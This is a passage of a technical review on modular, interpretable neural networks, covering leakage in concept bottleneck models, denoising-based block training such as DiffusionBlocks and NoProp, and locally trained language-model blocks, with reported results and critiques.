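The joint scheme trains both blocks at once, with a weight $\lambda$ on the concepts:

$$\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big)\Big]$$

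The independent and sequential schemes use local objectives. Joint training is end-to-end, with an extra loss at the concept layer. All three use the same architecture and concept labels, so comparing the sequential and joint schemes is close to a clean test of the effect of training the blocks in isolation.

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. One has 36,369 knee X-rays, which the network grades for arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. The table gives the root mean square error for the knees and the percentage of wrong answers for the birds. The standard network was trained without a concept loss, so the researchers used linear probes to read the concepts from it.

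| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Isolating the concept block lowered accuracy by about four points on the bird task and did not lower it on the knee task. Concepts were much easier to read from any of the three bottleneck models than from the standard network, but they were about as easy to read from the joint model as from the isolated ones. The gain in readability therefore came from the concept labels, and isolation added almost nothing.

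A robustness test showed the same pattern. Koh and colleagues trained the models on images with each bird species pasted onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the three bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%.

### Correcting concepts by hand

If the concept block predicts a bone spur where a radiologist sees none, the radiologist can change that value and rerun the label block. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

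Isolation made more difference here. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model had the lowest error. With none corrected, it was slightly worse than the others because its label block had learned from true concepts, so imperfect predictions were unfamiliar inputs. This is a mild case of the mismatch that can arise between separately trained blocks. In the joint knee model, corrections slightly increased the error when the concept weight was 0.01 instead of 1.

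On birds, corrections helped the independent model most and did not help the joint model. This may be partly because the joint model's label block received raw scores with no fixed maximum, so the researchers had to pick a somewhat arbitrary value to stand for "yes". When they passed probabilities between the blocks instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

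### When 0.6 and 0.7 mean different animals

A concept is either present or absent, but the concept block usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, called a soft concept. The exact value can carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, with equal numbers of each, and its only concept is "has fur". The true value is 1 for every animal, so a label block given the true values can't do better than 50% accuracy. But suppose the concept block gives cats a score of 0.7 and dogs 0.6. The label block can then output "cat" for scores above 0.65 and "dog" for scores below it, and get every animal right. Both scores round to 1, so an inspector who rounds them will find that the concept block is also right every time.

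Joint training favors this code. If every animal scores 0.7, the usual logarithmic penalty is 0.36 for the concept and 0.69 for the label, a total of 1.05 with $\lambda=1$. Lowering the dogs' score to 0.6 raises the average concept penalty to 0.43, but the label penalty can fall almost to zero. Scores of 0.99 and 0.98 would carry the same information with an even smaller total penalty.

Sequential training does not reward the concept block for separating cats from dogs. The block may still give dogs lower scores, perhaps because short fur is harder to see, and the label block can learn the cut-off afterwards. Independent training produces the same concept block, but the label block is trained only on true values, which are all 1, so it cannot learn that 0.6 means "dog".

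Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If an inspector sees that a dog is furry and changes its "furry" score from 0.6 to 1, the score crosses the cut-off, and the sequential or joint model changes its answer to "cat".

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that soft scores $\hat{c}$ add about the label once the hard, yes-or-no concepts $c$ are known:

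$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat{c},c)$$

Here $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the example, "has fur" leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft score removes it all, so the leakage is one bit.

### Which training schemes leak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage on the knee X-rays by allowing each model only one concept. For comparison, they predicted the grade from that concept's true value. Averaged over the ten concepts, the error was 0.69 with the true value, 0.68 with independent training, 0.64 with sequential training and 0.47 with joint training. With only one supposed concept, the joint model's error was thus close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten.

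They concluded that the joint model leaked and that the other two behaved much like the true concept. However, the sequential model had a lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and an equal error for the tenth, which suggests that it leaked a little too.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed more clearly that sequential models leak. They trained a concept block to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits, so both answers were always no. They then froze this block and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. The second block reached 69% accuracy with the soft scores, compared with the 50% it would have reached with the true concepts.

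The concept block had received no information about whether digits were odd or even. Its scores reflected how far each image lay from the boundary for "4" or "5", so they preserved part of the arrangement of the images. The "4" score, for instance, had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Meaningless concepts also worked. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and defined each concept as lying on one side of a boundary. In classifying four digits as odd or even, 100 such concepts gave 92.4% accuracy with soft scores and 78.3% with hard values. Hard concepts therefore leak less, but enough of them together can still carry unintended information about an image.

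Joint training leaks the most information when the concept list omits an important concept. In an artificial task that depended on three unrelated concepts, a network trained on the true values of two of them reached 75% accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts exceeded 90%, and both of its concept outputs carried information about the third concept.

Leakage thus depends on how both blocks learn. When the concept block is trained in isolation, it is not trained to encode the label, but the label block can still learn to use any extra information in the concept scores. Independent training prevents the label block from learning to use that information.

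Even independent training doesn't guarantee that a concept score depends on the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. They caution that saliency methods may not suit these models, but later tests on bird images support the same conclusion.

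### Closing the channel

The simplest remedy is to pass only hard (rounded) concepts to the label block. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, while hard ones reduced it to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. Rounding also discards the concept block's uncertainty, which can be useful. The same paper recovered some of this uncertainty by running the concept block repeatedly with different neurons switched off at random, rounding each time and averaging the resulting predictions.

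Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to make hard concepts as accurate as soft ones. An ordinary concept block predicts each concept separately, so it can't capture the fact that fur and scales rarely occur together. Their autoregressive version predicts the concepts one after another, using earlier predictions to help with later ones. The table shows results on birds, in per cent. The middle column is the share of images for which all 112 concepts are right.

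| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=0.1$ | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The joint model with the low concept weight got the species right four times out of five but almost never got every concept right, so its list of concepts did not faithfully explain its answer. Correcting the concepts made the sequential and joint models worse but improved the independent and hard ones.

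Havasi and colleagues blame leakage for the soft models' lower concept accuracy, but leakage can't explain all of it. The soft independent model's concept block learned from concept labels alone, like the hard model's, yet scored 20 points lower. Training length may explain some of the difference, since the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60.

When the list of concepts is incomplete, hard concepts limit accuracy however well the block predicts them. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no units that the network learns for itself. They also defined a completeness score,

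$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

which is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. It equals 1 when the image adds nothing to them. The side channel brought the hard models up to the accuracy of the soft joint ones, and corrections still worked about as well as with the full list of concepts.

The side channel puts the unexplained information in a known part of the network, but its units are not named concepts. An inspector can measure how much accuracy depends on the channel by leaving it out of predictions. The method also takes more computation. On a dataset of hospital records, one training pass took 24 seconds for a soft model, 173 for the autoregressive model and 309 with the side channel.

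Another approach keeps soft scores but penalizes excess information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that an output that predicts a concept well may also encode other things, so they add a penalty that pushes each output to keep only what is relevant to its own concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a similar penalty and reports less leakage with no loss of accuracy.

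### Measuring leakage, and the trouble with the birds

Recent work usually measures leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest. It then measures how much better the learned scores predict the label than the true values do, and averages the positive differences. In one example, the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that the person is male.

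*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two other scores. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. In a single training run of each design, concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers. A design called ECBM scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses the concepts.

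These scores can fail to reveal a problem with the bird dataset. Its original labels record what one person saw in each photograph. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same concepts. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, even when its wings are hidden.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these species-wide labels agree with the original ones only about 82% of the time. A concept block that reported what was visible in each photograph would therefore seem wrong on nearly a fifth of the concepts. Koh and colleagues' models were wrong on only 3 or 4%, so they must often have recognised the species and reported its typical features. Isolating the block can't prevent this, because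 each species has its own list of concepts, so predicting the list amounts to predicting the species. The knee X-rays don't have this problem, since each has its own concept labels.

When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true concepts for each photograph, the best identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly. The labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit for predictions based only on the concepts, but models on this dataset commonly exceed 70%.

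To find where the extra accuracy came from, the researchers froze various concept blocks and measured how well the concept scores predicted the species. Scores from a standard ResNet-50 predicted it with 72% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43% when each score could depend only on a small patch of the image. Adding the species loss to the concept block's training raised species accuracy again but made the concepts less accurate. Most of the species information entered the scores because they could depend on the whole bird, so for this dataset, limiting how much of the image each score can depend on seems to matter more than stopping gradients.

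Small patches also let the researchers check where in the image a score came from. With species-wide labels, scores for the body, wing and tail often relied on the head. A concept embedding model's scores barely changed when the researchers covered the relevant part of the bird.

### Whether leakage can be harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent model reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3%, and its concept predictions were about as good. Its training included a loss that scores the label prediction after setting every concept to its true value, which encourages the label block to use the named concepts. Without this loss, correcting the concepts did little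 to improve such a large hybrid's predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used to predict a species. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two independent models with different random starts. This shows that the hybrid relies on similar concepts, but 500 small weights can still have a large combined effect. Most of its 26-point lead presumably comes from information that the concepts do not describe. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that if concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain the task either. Both points are fair, but the less accurate model's answer depends much less on information that an inspector cannot name.

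Corrections can still go wrong in such hybrids. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proved that models can come arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for harmless leakage and still do much worse after a correction. The label block may have learned to combine the concept block's errors with the unnamed activations, so correcting one without the other can make its predictions worse.

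They then trained hybrids on sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections, though usually only slightly. Adding a loss that penalizes each harmful correction lowered the share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. Verghese and colleagues stopped that loss's gradient at the concept scores, so that training could not reduce the penalty by changing the concept block's outputs.

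## Blocks trained as successive denoising steps

Concept bottleneck models give a block a job that a person can name, but someone has to choose the concepts and label the data with them. *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) needs no concept labels because it trains each block to remove some of the noise from a noisy copy of the answer. Sakana AI, where two of the three researchers work, describes a block's role as moving the representation a little closer to the target than the previous block did. The idea comes from diffusion models, which many image generators use.

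### Removing noise a step at a time

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a clean example $y$, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, and adds random noise:

$$z_\sigma=y+\sigma\epsilon$$

Each entry of $\epsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the noise level $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. A network called a denoiser, $D(z,\sigma)$, predicts $y$ from the noisy example $z$ and the noise level. Its loss is the squared error.

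Many clean examples could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction is their average, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $z$ is $y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best prediction of $y$ is then $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$. If $z=1$ and $\sigma=2$, either value of $y$ could easily have produced $z$, and the best prediction is 0.24. If $\sigma=0.5$, the best prediction is 0.999. As the noise decreases, a good denoiser's output moves from an average of many clean examples toward a single one.

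To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and lowers $\sigma$ in steps. The standard equation for how $z$ should change along the way is

$$\frac{dz}{d\sigma}=\frac{z-D(z,\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

A step from $\sigma$ down to a lower level $\sigma'$ changes the noise level by $\sigma'-\sigma$, which is negative. Multiplying the right-hand side by this change gives

$$z'=z+\frac{\sigma-\sigma'}{\sigma}\big(D(z,\sigma)-z\big)$$

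Each step therefore moves $z$ part of the way towards the prediction. For example, if $z=3$, the prediction is 1, and the noise level falls from 2 to 1, then $z$ moves halfway, to 2. A last step to $\sigma'=0$ would move $z$ all the way to the prediction. Shing and colleagues' printed equation has the bracket reversed, which would move $z$ from 3 to 4, away from the prediction. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), which applies the method to text, gives the rule with the correct sign.

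### Turning a network into denoising blocks

Many modern networks, including transformers, have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input:

$$z_\ell=z_{\ell-1}+f_\ell(z_{\ell-1})$$

A denoising step also adds a correction to the current value. Shing and colleagues use this resemblance to turn a stack of layers into a series of denoising steps. The network has to be modified and trained for this purpose, and they don't claim that an ordinary trained network already removes noise.

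Shing and colleagues first cut the network into blocks and assign each block a range of noise levels. They then give every block two extra inputs, the noisy target $z$ and the noise level $\sigma$, which typically adjusts the scale and offset of the block's activations. In an image classifier, the target is a class embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the correct class. Each block sees the image and a noisy class embedding, and its local objective is

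$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta_b)=\mathbb{E}\Big[w(\sigma)\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(f_{\theta_b}(x,\;y+\sigma\epsilon,\;\sigma),\;y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the input, $\sigma$ comes from block $b$'s own range, and $w(\sigma)$ balances the noise levels against one another. The inner loss is squared error for images and cross-entropy for classes or words.

This separates the blocks more completely than the stopped gradients of earlier methods, where a greedily trained block still learns from the outputs of the blocks beneath it. Here each block's noisy input is made from the true answer, so a block needs neither gradients nor activations from its neighbours, and different machines can train the blocks without communicating. The blocks first work together at inference, when the high-noise block starts from pure noise and each block passes its partly denoised $z$ to the next.

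The loss allows this because nothing in it links one noise level to another. *Noise-Level Adjacency in Diffusion Training* (Tsui, Gu and Liu, 2026) proves that a model flexible enough to represent any function could solve each level as a separate problem, and that the order of the levels would make no difference.

Shing and colleagues choose the ranges by how often training visits each noise level. They draw $\log\sigma$ from a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2, restrict $\sigma$ to between 0.002 and 80, and give every block an equal share of the draws. With three blocks, the boundaries fall where one third and two thirds of the draws lie below. In a standard normal distribution those points are −0.431 and +0.431. The restriction removes almost nothing, so

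$$\sigma=e^{-1.2-1.2\times0.431}\approx0.18\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma=e^{-1.2+1.2\times0.431}\approx0.51$$

The first block takes the noise from 80 down to 0.51, the second from 0.51 to 0.18, and the third from 0.18 to 0.002. In most experiments the ranges overlap slightly to smooth the transition between blocks. The first range spans a factor of about 160 and the second less than 3, because training concentrates on the intermediate noise levels, which matter most for the quality of the result.

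On CIFAR-10, equal shares gave better images than equal intervals of $\log\sigma$. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, was 38.0 with equal shares and 43.5 with equal intervals. The boundaries are therefore sound engineering choices, but their placement is unrelated to where the content of a representation changes.

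### Results, and how many blocks to use

The table compares converted networks with the originals. A higher MAUVE score means the generated text more closely resembles human text, and fewer bits per character mean the model predicts text better.

| Task | Blocks | Measure | End-to-end | DiffusionBlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-100 | 3 | Accuracy | 60.25% | 59.30% |
| Classifying Tiny ImageNet | 2 | Accuracy | 35.32% | 36.16% |
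| Generating CIFAR-10 images | 3 | FID | 39.83 | 37.20 |
| Generating ImageNet images | 3 | FID | 12.09 | 10.63 |
| Filling in masked text (text8) | 3 | Bits per character | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Continuing text (LM1B) | 4 | MAUVE | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Continuing text (OpenWebText) | 4 | MAUVE | 0.85 | 0.82 |

These are good results for isolated blocks, although the networks were small and some of the baselines weak. The comparison with forward-forward is less informative, because the method was probably adapted poorly to the same transformer. The adapted version classified only 7.85% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, while other researchers have reached almost 50% with forward-forward methods designed for different architectures. In the text-continuation tests, the end-to-end model chose its words partly at random while the divided model always chose the most likely one, which may explain some of the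 difference on LM1B.

Shing and colleagues also varied the number of blocks while keeping the total number of layers fixed, with no overlap between the noise ranges.

| Number of blocks | 1 (end-to-end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, FID | 12.09 | 9.90 | 11.11 | 11.90 | 14.43 |
| CIFAR-10, FID | 39.83 | 35.47 | 38.03 | 45.43 | 53.32 |
| LM1B, MAUVE | – | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

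The denoising networks improved at first as blocks were added, whereas Wang and colleagues' locally trained classifiers got steadily worse. This is probably partly because every denoising block receives the full input again, so later blocks can still use details that an early block discarded. Shing and colleagues suggest two other causes, that each block learns directly from the target and that blocks benefit from specialising in a noise range, but they have no theory of the effect yet.

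Tsui and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of parameters among specialised networks made the generated images worse. On CIFAR-10, four separate networks with 14 million parameters in total had an FID of 7.11, compared with 4.68 for one network of that size (lower is better). Four networks as wide as the single one matched it, at 4.65, but needed four times as many parameters. They attribute the gap to features that help at several neighbouring noise levels, which a shared network can learn once. Their result may differ from that of Shing and colleagues because they made their separate networks narrower rather than shallower. If Tsui and colleagues are right about shared features, separately trained blocks probably each learn their own version of many common features, and someone inspecting the whole network would have to identify the same feature, such as an edge detector, several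 times.

Another comparison suggests that giving each network a continuous range of noise levels is at least a sensible way to divide the work. When each of the four small networks instead handled every fourth step across the whole range, the FID worsened from 7.11 to 9.59.

Blocks also can't be very small without hurting performance. Toth and Oprisa divided about 12 transformer layers into blocks in several ways and trained them briefly on text. The loss was 2.73 with twelve one-layer blocks and 2.20 with three four-layer blocks. The best-performing arrangement therefore had the largest blocks to interpret.

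### NoProp and representations designed in advance

Li, Teh and Pascanu (2025), in *NoProp*, developed a similar method at about the same time, for image classifiers only. Their network has ten blocks. In training, each block receives the image and a noisy class embedding and predicts the clean embedding $u_y$. In use, block $t$ computes

$$z_t=b_t\,z_{t-1}+a_t\,\hat{u}_t+\sqrt{c_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\hat{u}_t$ is the block's prediction from the image and $z_{t-1}$. A fixed noise schedule determines $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$. As in DiffusionBlocks, the new value mixes the old one with the prediction, but NoProp also adds fresh noise at each step. The local loss is the squared distance between $\hat{u}_t$ and $u_y$, with a weight that depends on how much clearer the signal becomes at that step.

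With the simplest class embeddings, NoProp correctly classified 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 45.9% of CIFAR-100 images. A network with the same kind of blocks, trained end to end, scored 79.9% and 45.9%. When Shing and colleagues applied DiffusionBlocks to a version of this architecture, they got 46.9% on CIFAR-100. *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026) has since applied NoProp's objective to time series.

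Li and colleagues say that NoProp "does not learn hierarchical representations – at least not in the usual sense". Researchers generally think that deep networks learn a hierarchy in which lower layers detect simple features such as edges and higher layers combine them into more abstract ones. Li and colleagues argue that NoProp relies on representations designed by the user instead of learning any, because the user decides in advance that each block should output a class embedding with a certain amount of noise. They take the method's accuracy as a reason to ask whether deep learning needs learned representations.

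The claim is right about what the blocks pass to each other but not about what happens inside them. Each block extracts features from the image with its own convolutional layers, then combines them with the noisy embedding in further layers. The block learns all of this by backpropagation, so nobody designed the features, and they could well form a small hierarchy. But NoProp has no hierarchy that runs from block to block. The tenth block can't build on image features from the first nine, because it receives only an estimate of the label from them.

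This makes the connections between blocks easier to interpret but leaves more to interpret inside them. Ten blocks each process the image in their own way, so a full explanation would have to cover all ten.

One version of NoProp makes each class embedding the same size as an image and initializes it as a typical photograph of the class. Li and colleagues display the trained embeddings as pictures and interpret them as learned prototypes. These pictures show what the blocks are trained to predict, but not how a block matches a new image to a prototype.

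### Reading the answer between blocks

In a denoising classifier, the interface has a meaning fixed before training, and it concerns the answer. Suppose the three-block network described above takes one step per block. The input to the first block is pure noise, $80\epsilon$. By the update rule, the second block receives

$$z_1=\frac{0.51}{80}\cdot80\epsilon+\Big(1-\frac{0.51}{80}\Big)D_1\approx0.99\,D_1+0.51\,\epsilon$$

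where $D_1$ is the first block's prediction. Apart from the noise, the interface consists of the first block's answer. If that block considers a horse 60% likely and a deer 40% likely, $D_1$ can simply be the average of the two class embeddings with those weights. An inspector can read this off directly, without fitting a linear probe to data.

That is an advantage, but the inspector learns only the first block's output. The evidence for that output, such as a long neck or a patch of grass, stays inside the block because only $z$ passes between blocks.

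The assigned role is even less informative about the low-noise blocks. In the earlier example, where the answer is +1 or −1, the sign of $z$ is right in all but about one case in 80 million at a noise level of 0.18. A block trained at or below that level could score very well by rounding $z$ to the nearest possible answer, without using the image. It would do its assigned job of moving $z$ closer to the target but contribute nothing to the decision.

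Toth and Oprisa ran into this problem with text. When they trained small blocks at noise levels from 0.1 to 2, the blocks appeared to predict the next byte very well, because the correct byte was still recognizable in the noisy input. When the joined network had to start from pure noise, its loss was 14.3, compared with 5.5 for guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes. Raising the noise range to between 1 and 10 lowered the loss to 2.8, since the blocks then had to use the preceding text.

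Shing and colleagues' image classifier worked even though its noise range reached down to 0.002, so easy low-noise tasks don't always ruin a network. Such tasks do make it plausible that the first block does most of the classifying and the other two mostly confirm its answer. Measuring the accuracy of each block's own prediction would test this, but the paper reports only the whole network's accuracy. The experiments in the main text and appendices measure accuracy, the quality of generated images and text, memory and speed, not interpretability.

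In image generation, dividing the network into blocks barely changes what passes between steps. An ordinary diffusion model also passes only a partly denoised image from one step to the next, and a person can view its prediction at every step. The end-to-end model for ImageNet runs all 24 of its layers at each of 50 steps, while the three-block version runs only the eight layers responsible for the current noise level. Someone tracing a single step therefore has a third as many layers to follow, but must understand three unrelated sets of weights to explain how a whole image is generated.

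### Concepts at different noise levels

Knowing a block's noise range would be much more useful if each range corresponded to a particular kind of content, such as layout for the first block and texture for the last. Several studies have examined when different concepts appear during image generation, but they all used ordinary diffusion models, which use the same weights at every noise level. They therefore offer only indirect evidence about separately trained blocks.

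In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, to find nameable features at the start, middle and end of denoising. They labelled each feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active, then used the features to predict where objects would appear in the finished image. At the first step, the overlap between predicted and actual regions was already about 0.26, where 1 is perfect. By the middle of denoising, the overlap had nearly stopped improving.

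They then changed the features to see the effect. In one test, they tried to force an object, such as a dog or a phone, into a chosen quarter of the picture, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. In the other, they tried to change the style or setting of the whole picture. They counted a style edit as a success if it made the image more similar to the target concept.

| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits |
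|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Late | 23% | 78% |

Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture, and late ones changed only small textural details, so the success rates at those stages overstate how well the edits worked. The features also became more distinct over time, with the average similarity between different concepts falling from 0.43 to 0.34. Tinaz and colleagues expect other architectures to behave similarly, because they think the denoising objective matters more than the network's exact design. If they are right, a separately trained high-noise block would probably handle mostly layout.

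Their first result also shows that reading only a block's estimate of the target can miss information inside the network. At the first step, the model's predicted image showed nothing recognisable, but its internal features already indicated roughly where the objects would go.

Other studies also find that timing matters, but they differ on which concepts must come early. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started generating an image from one prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched partway to one that added a concept, such as "old". They used a second model to check whether the concept appeared in the image. Across five image generators and about 800 descriptions, they found that style, weather, season and time of day had to be added early, while age and gender could be added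 later. The timing also depended on the generator and the context. For example, a horse had to be added unusually early when the scene was a living room.

By that measure, style belongs to the early steps, whereas Tinaz and colleagues could edit it best in the middle ones. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) tracked concepts in the parts of the network that respond to the prompt and found that style stayed active longest, followed by objects such as churches, then content such as nudity. All three results may be correct, because a concept can need to enter early, respond best to editing in the middle and remain active until late. In that case, a block's noise range alone would not justify labelling it "style".

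Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, give a further reason for caution. They added noise to a photograph, let a diffusion model remove it, and compared the new image with the original. A little noise changed only details. At a certain threshold the class suddenly changed, for example from a dog to a jaguar. Details could survive even beyond the threshold, and the jaguar had the dog's paws and ears. They show, both in photographs and in a mathematical model of layered data, that low-level features change gradually over the whole process, whereas earlier researchers had thought that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. A block trained to remove heavy noise would therefore handle some fine detail as well as the general subject.

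A designer could still try to place the boundaries where particular features form. *Critical windows* (2024) analyses data with distinct groups and shows when such a boundary could exist. Suppose images within a group differ by about 1 unit and the groups are about 10 units apart. At a noise level of 3, a denoiser can tell the groups apart but not the members of a group, so the feature that defines the group emerges in a window somewhere between noise levels of about 1 and 10. The window exists only if images that share the feature are closer to one another than to the rest. Real images have many features with overlapping windows, so a boundary that suited one feature would fall inside the windows of others. Shing and colleagues did not choose their boundaries, at 0.18 and 0.51, to follow such windows.

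Separate training could also make features harder to follow over time. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at every tenth step of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A linear formula applied to one recording predicted 67% of the variation in the next. They then removed this predictable part and obtained features that could show when a change of prompt had taken effect.

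In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) used a single set of features to describe activations from four parts of a larger generator at all 50 steps. They found that a concept's activity moved from earlier to later parts of the network as denoising went on. Both methods benefit because the same weights run at every step. Separately trained blocks share no weights, and nothing in their objectives encourages them to represent a concept in the same way, so an inspector would probably need a new set of features for each block and a way to match features across blocks.

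This evidence about layout and style does not carry over to classifiers, where the noise is added to a label instead of an image. In the simplest version of NoProp, every class embedding is equally far from every other, so the noisy label cannot indicate that the answer is an animal before it indicates which animal. Learned embeddings might place related classes closer together, and then high-noise blocks could determine the broad category and later blocks the exact class. Each block would then have a role that a person could describe, but neither Li and colleagues nor Shing and colleagues tested for this.

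## Language models split into locally trained blocks

Denoising blocks can produce text, but only by replacing a language model's usual task, predicting the next token, with a different one. Other researchers have kept the usual task and trained each block to predict the next token itself. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one tenth gives 2.30.

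In *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020) split a 6-million-parameter transformer into locally trained blocks to speed up training, since isolated blocks can learn in parallel. The split model reached an easy loss target with about a quarter of the sequential computation that end-to-end training needed, but never matched its best loss. The best losses were 3.62 for end-to-end training, 3.73 for two blocks and 3.76 when every layer was its own block. When neighbouring blocks shared a layer, so that some gradient crossed the boundary, the best loss was 3.66.

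Laskin and colleagues warned that isolated layers might learn features that serve only their own objectives. They also compared the first-layer filters of image networks by eye. Networks cut into two or three large blocks had filters much like those of end-to-end networks, but networks with one layer per block had fewer edge detectors. Edge detectors are among the easiest features for a person to name, so this is weak evidence that very fine divisions make networks harder to interpret.

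### What isolation costs

Moon and colleagues applied the idea to models of 125 million and 400 million parameters, which they split into one, two or four equal blocks. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio chosen to use a fixed amount of computing efficiently. The last block used the model's ordinary output layer, and every other block had an auxiliary head that predicted the next token. They compared a simple feedforward auxiliary head with one that adds a transformer layer, which can combine information from different positions in the text.

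The table shows how much higher the loss was with local training than with end-to-end training, in nats per token. The end-to-end losses were 2.771 for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger. In the last column, the first block was also trained to predict the token after next.

| Model | Blocks | Simple head | Transformer head | Transformer head, first block looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
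| 125M | 2 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 125M | 4 | 0.132 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| 400M | 2 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 400M | 4 | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.062 |

Going from two blocks to four more than doubled the gap in every case. For comparison, moving from the 125M end-to-end model to the 400M one, with a matching increase in data, lowered the loss by 0.353 nats. The largest gap in the table, 0.132 nats, is about 37% of that improvement, and the smallest four-block gap at 400M, 0.062 nats, is about 18%.

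These comparisons fix the number of tokens but not the amount of computation. With four blocks, the transformer heads added 78% to the training computation of the 125M model and 39% to that of the 400M model. Moon and colleagues also ran each configuration with only one random seed. They estimate the noise at about 0.0025 nats, the difference between two runs that happened to have identical settings. The large differences in the table are therefore reliable, but the smallest ones, such as 0.078 against 0.074, are doubtful.

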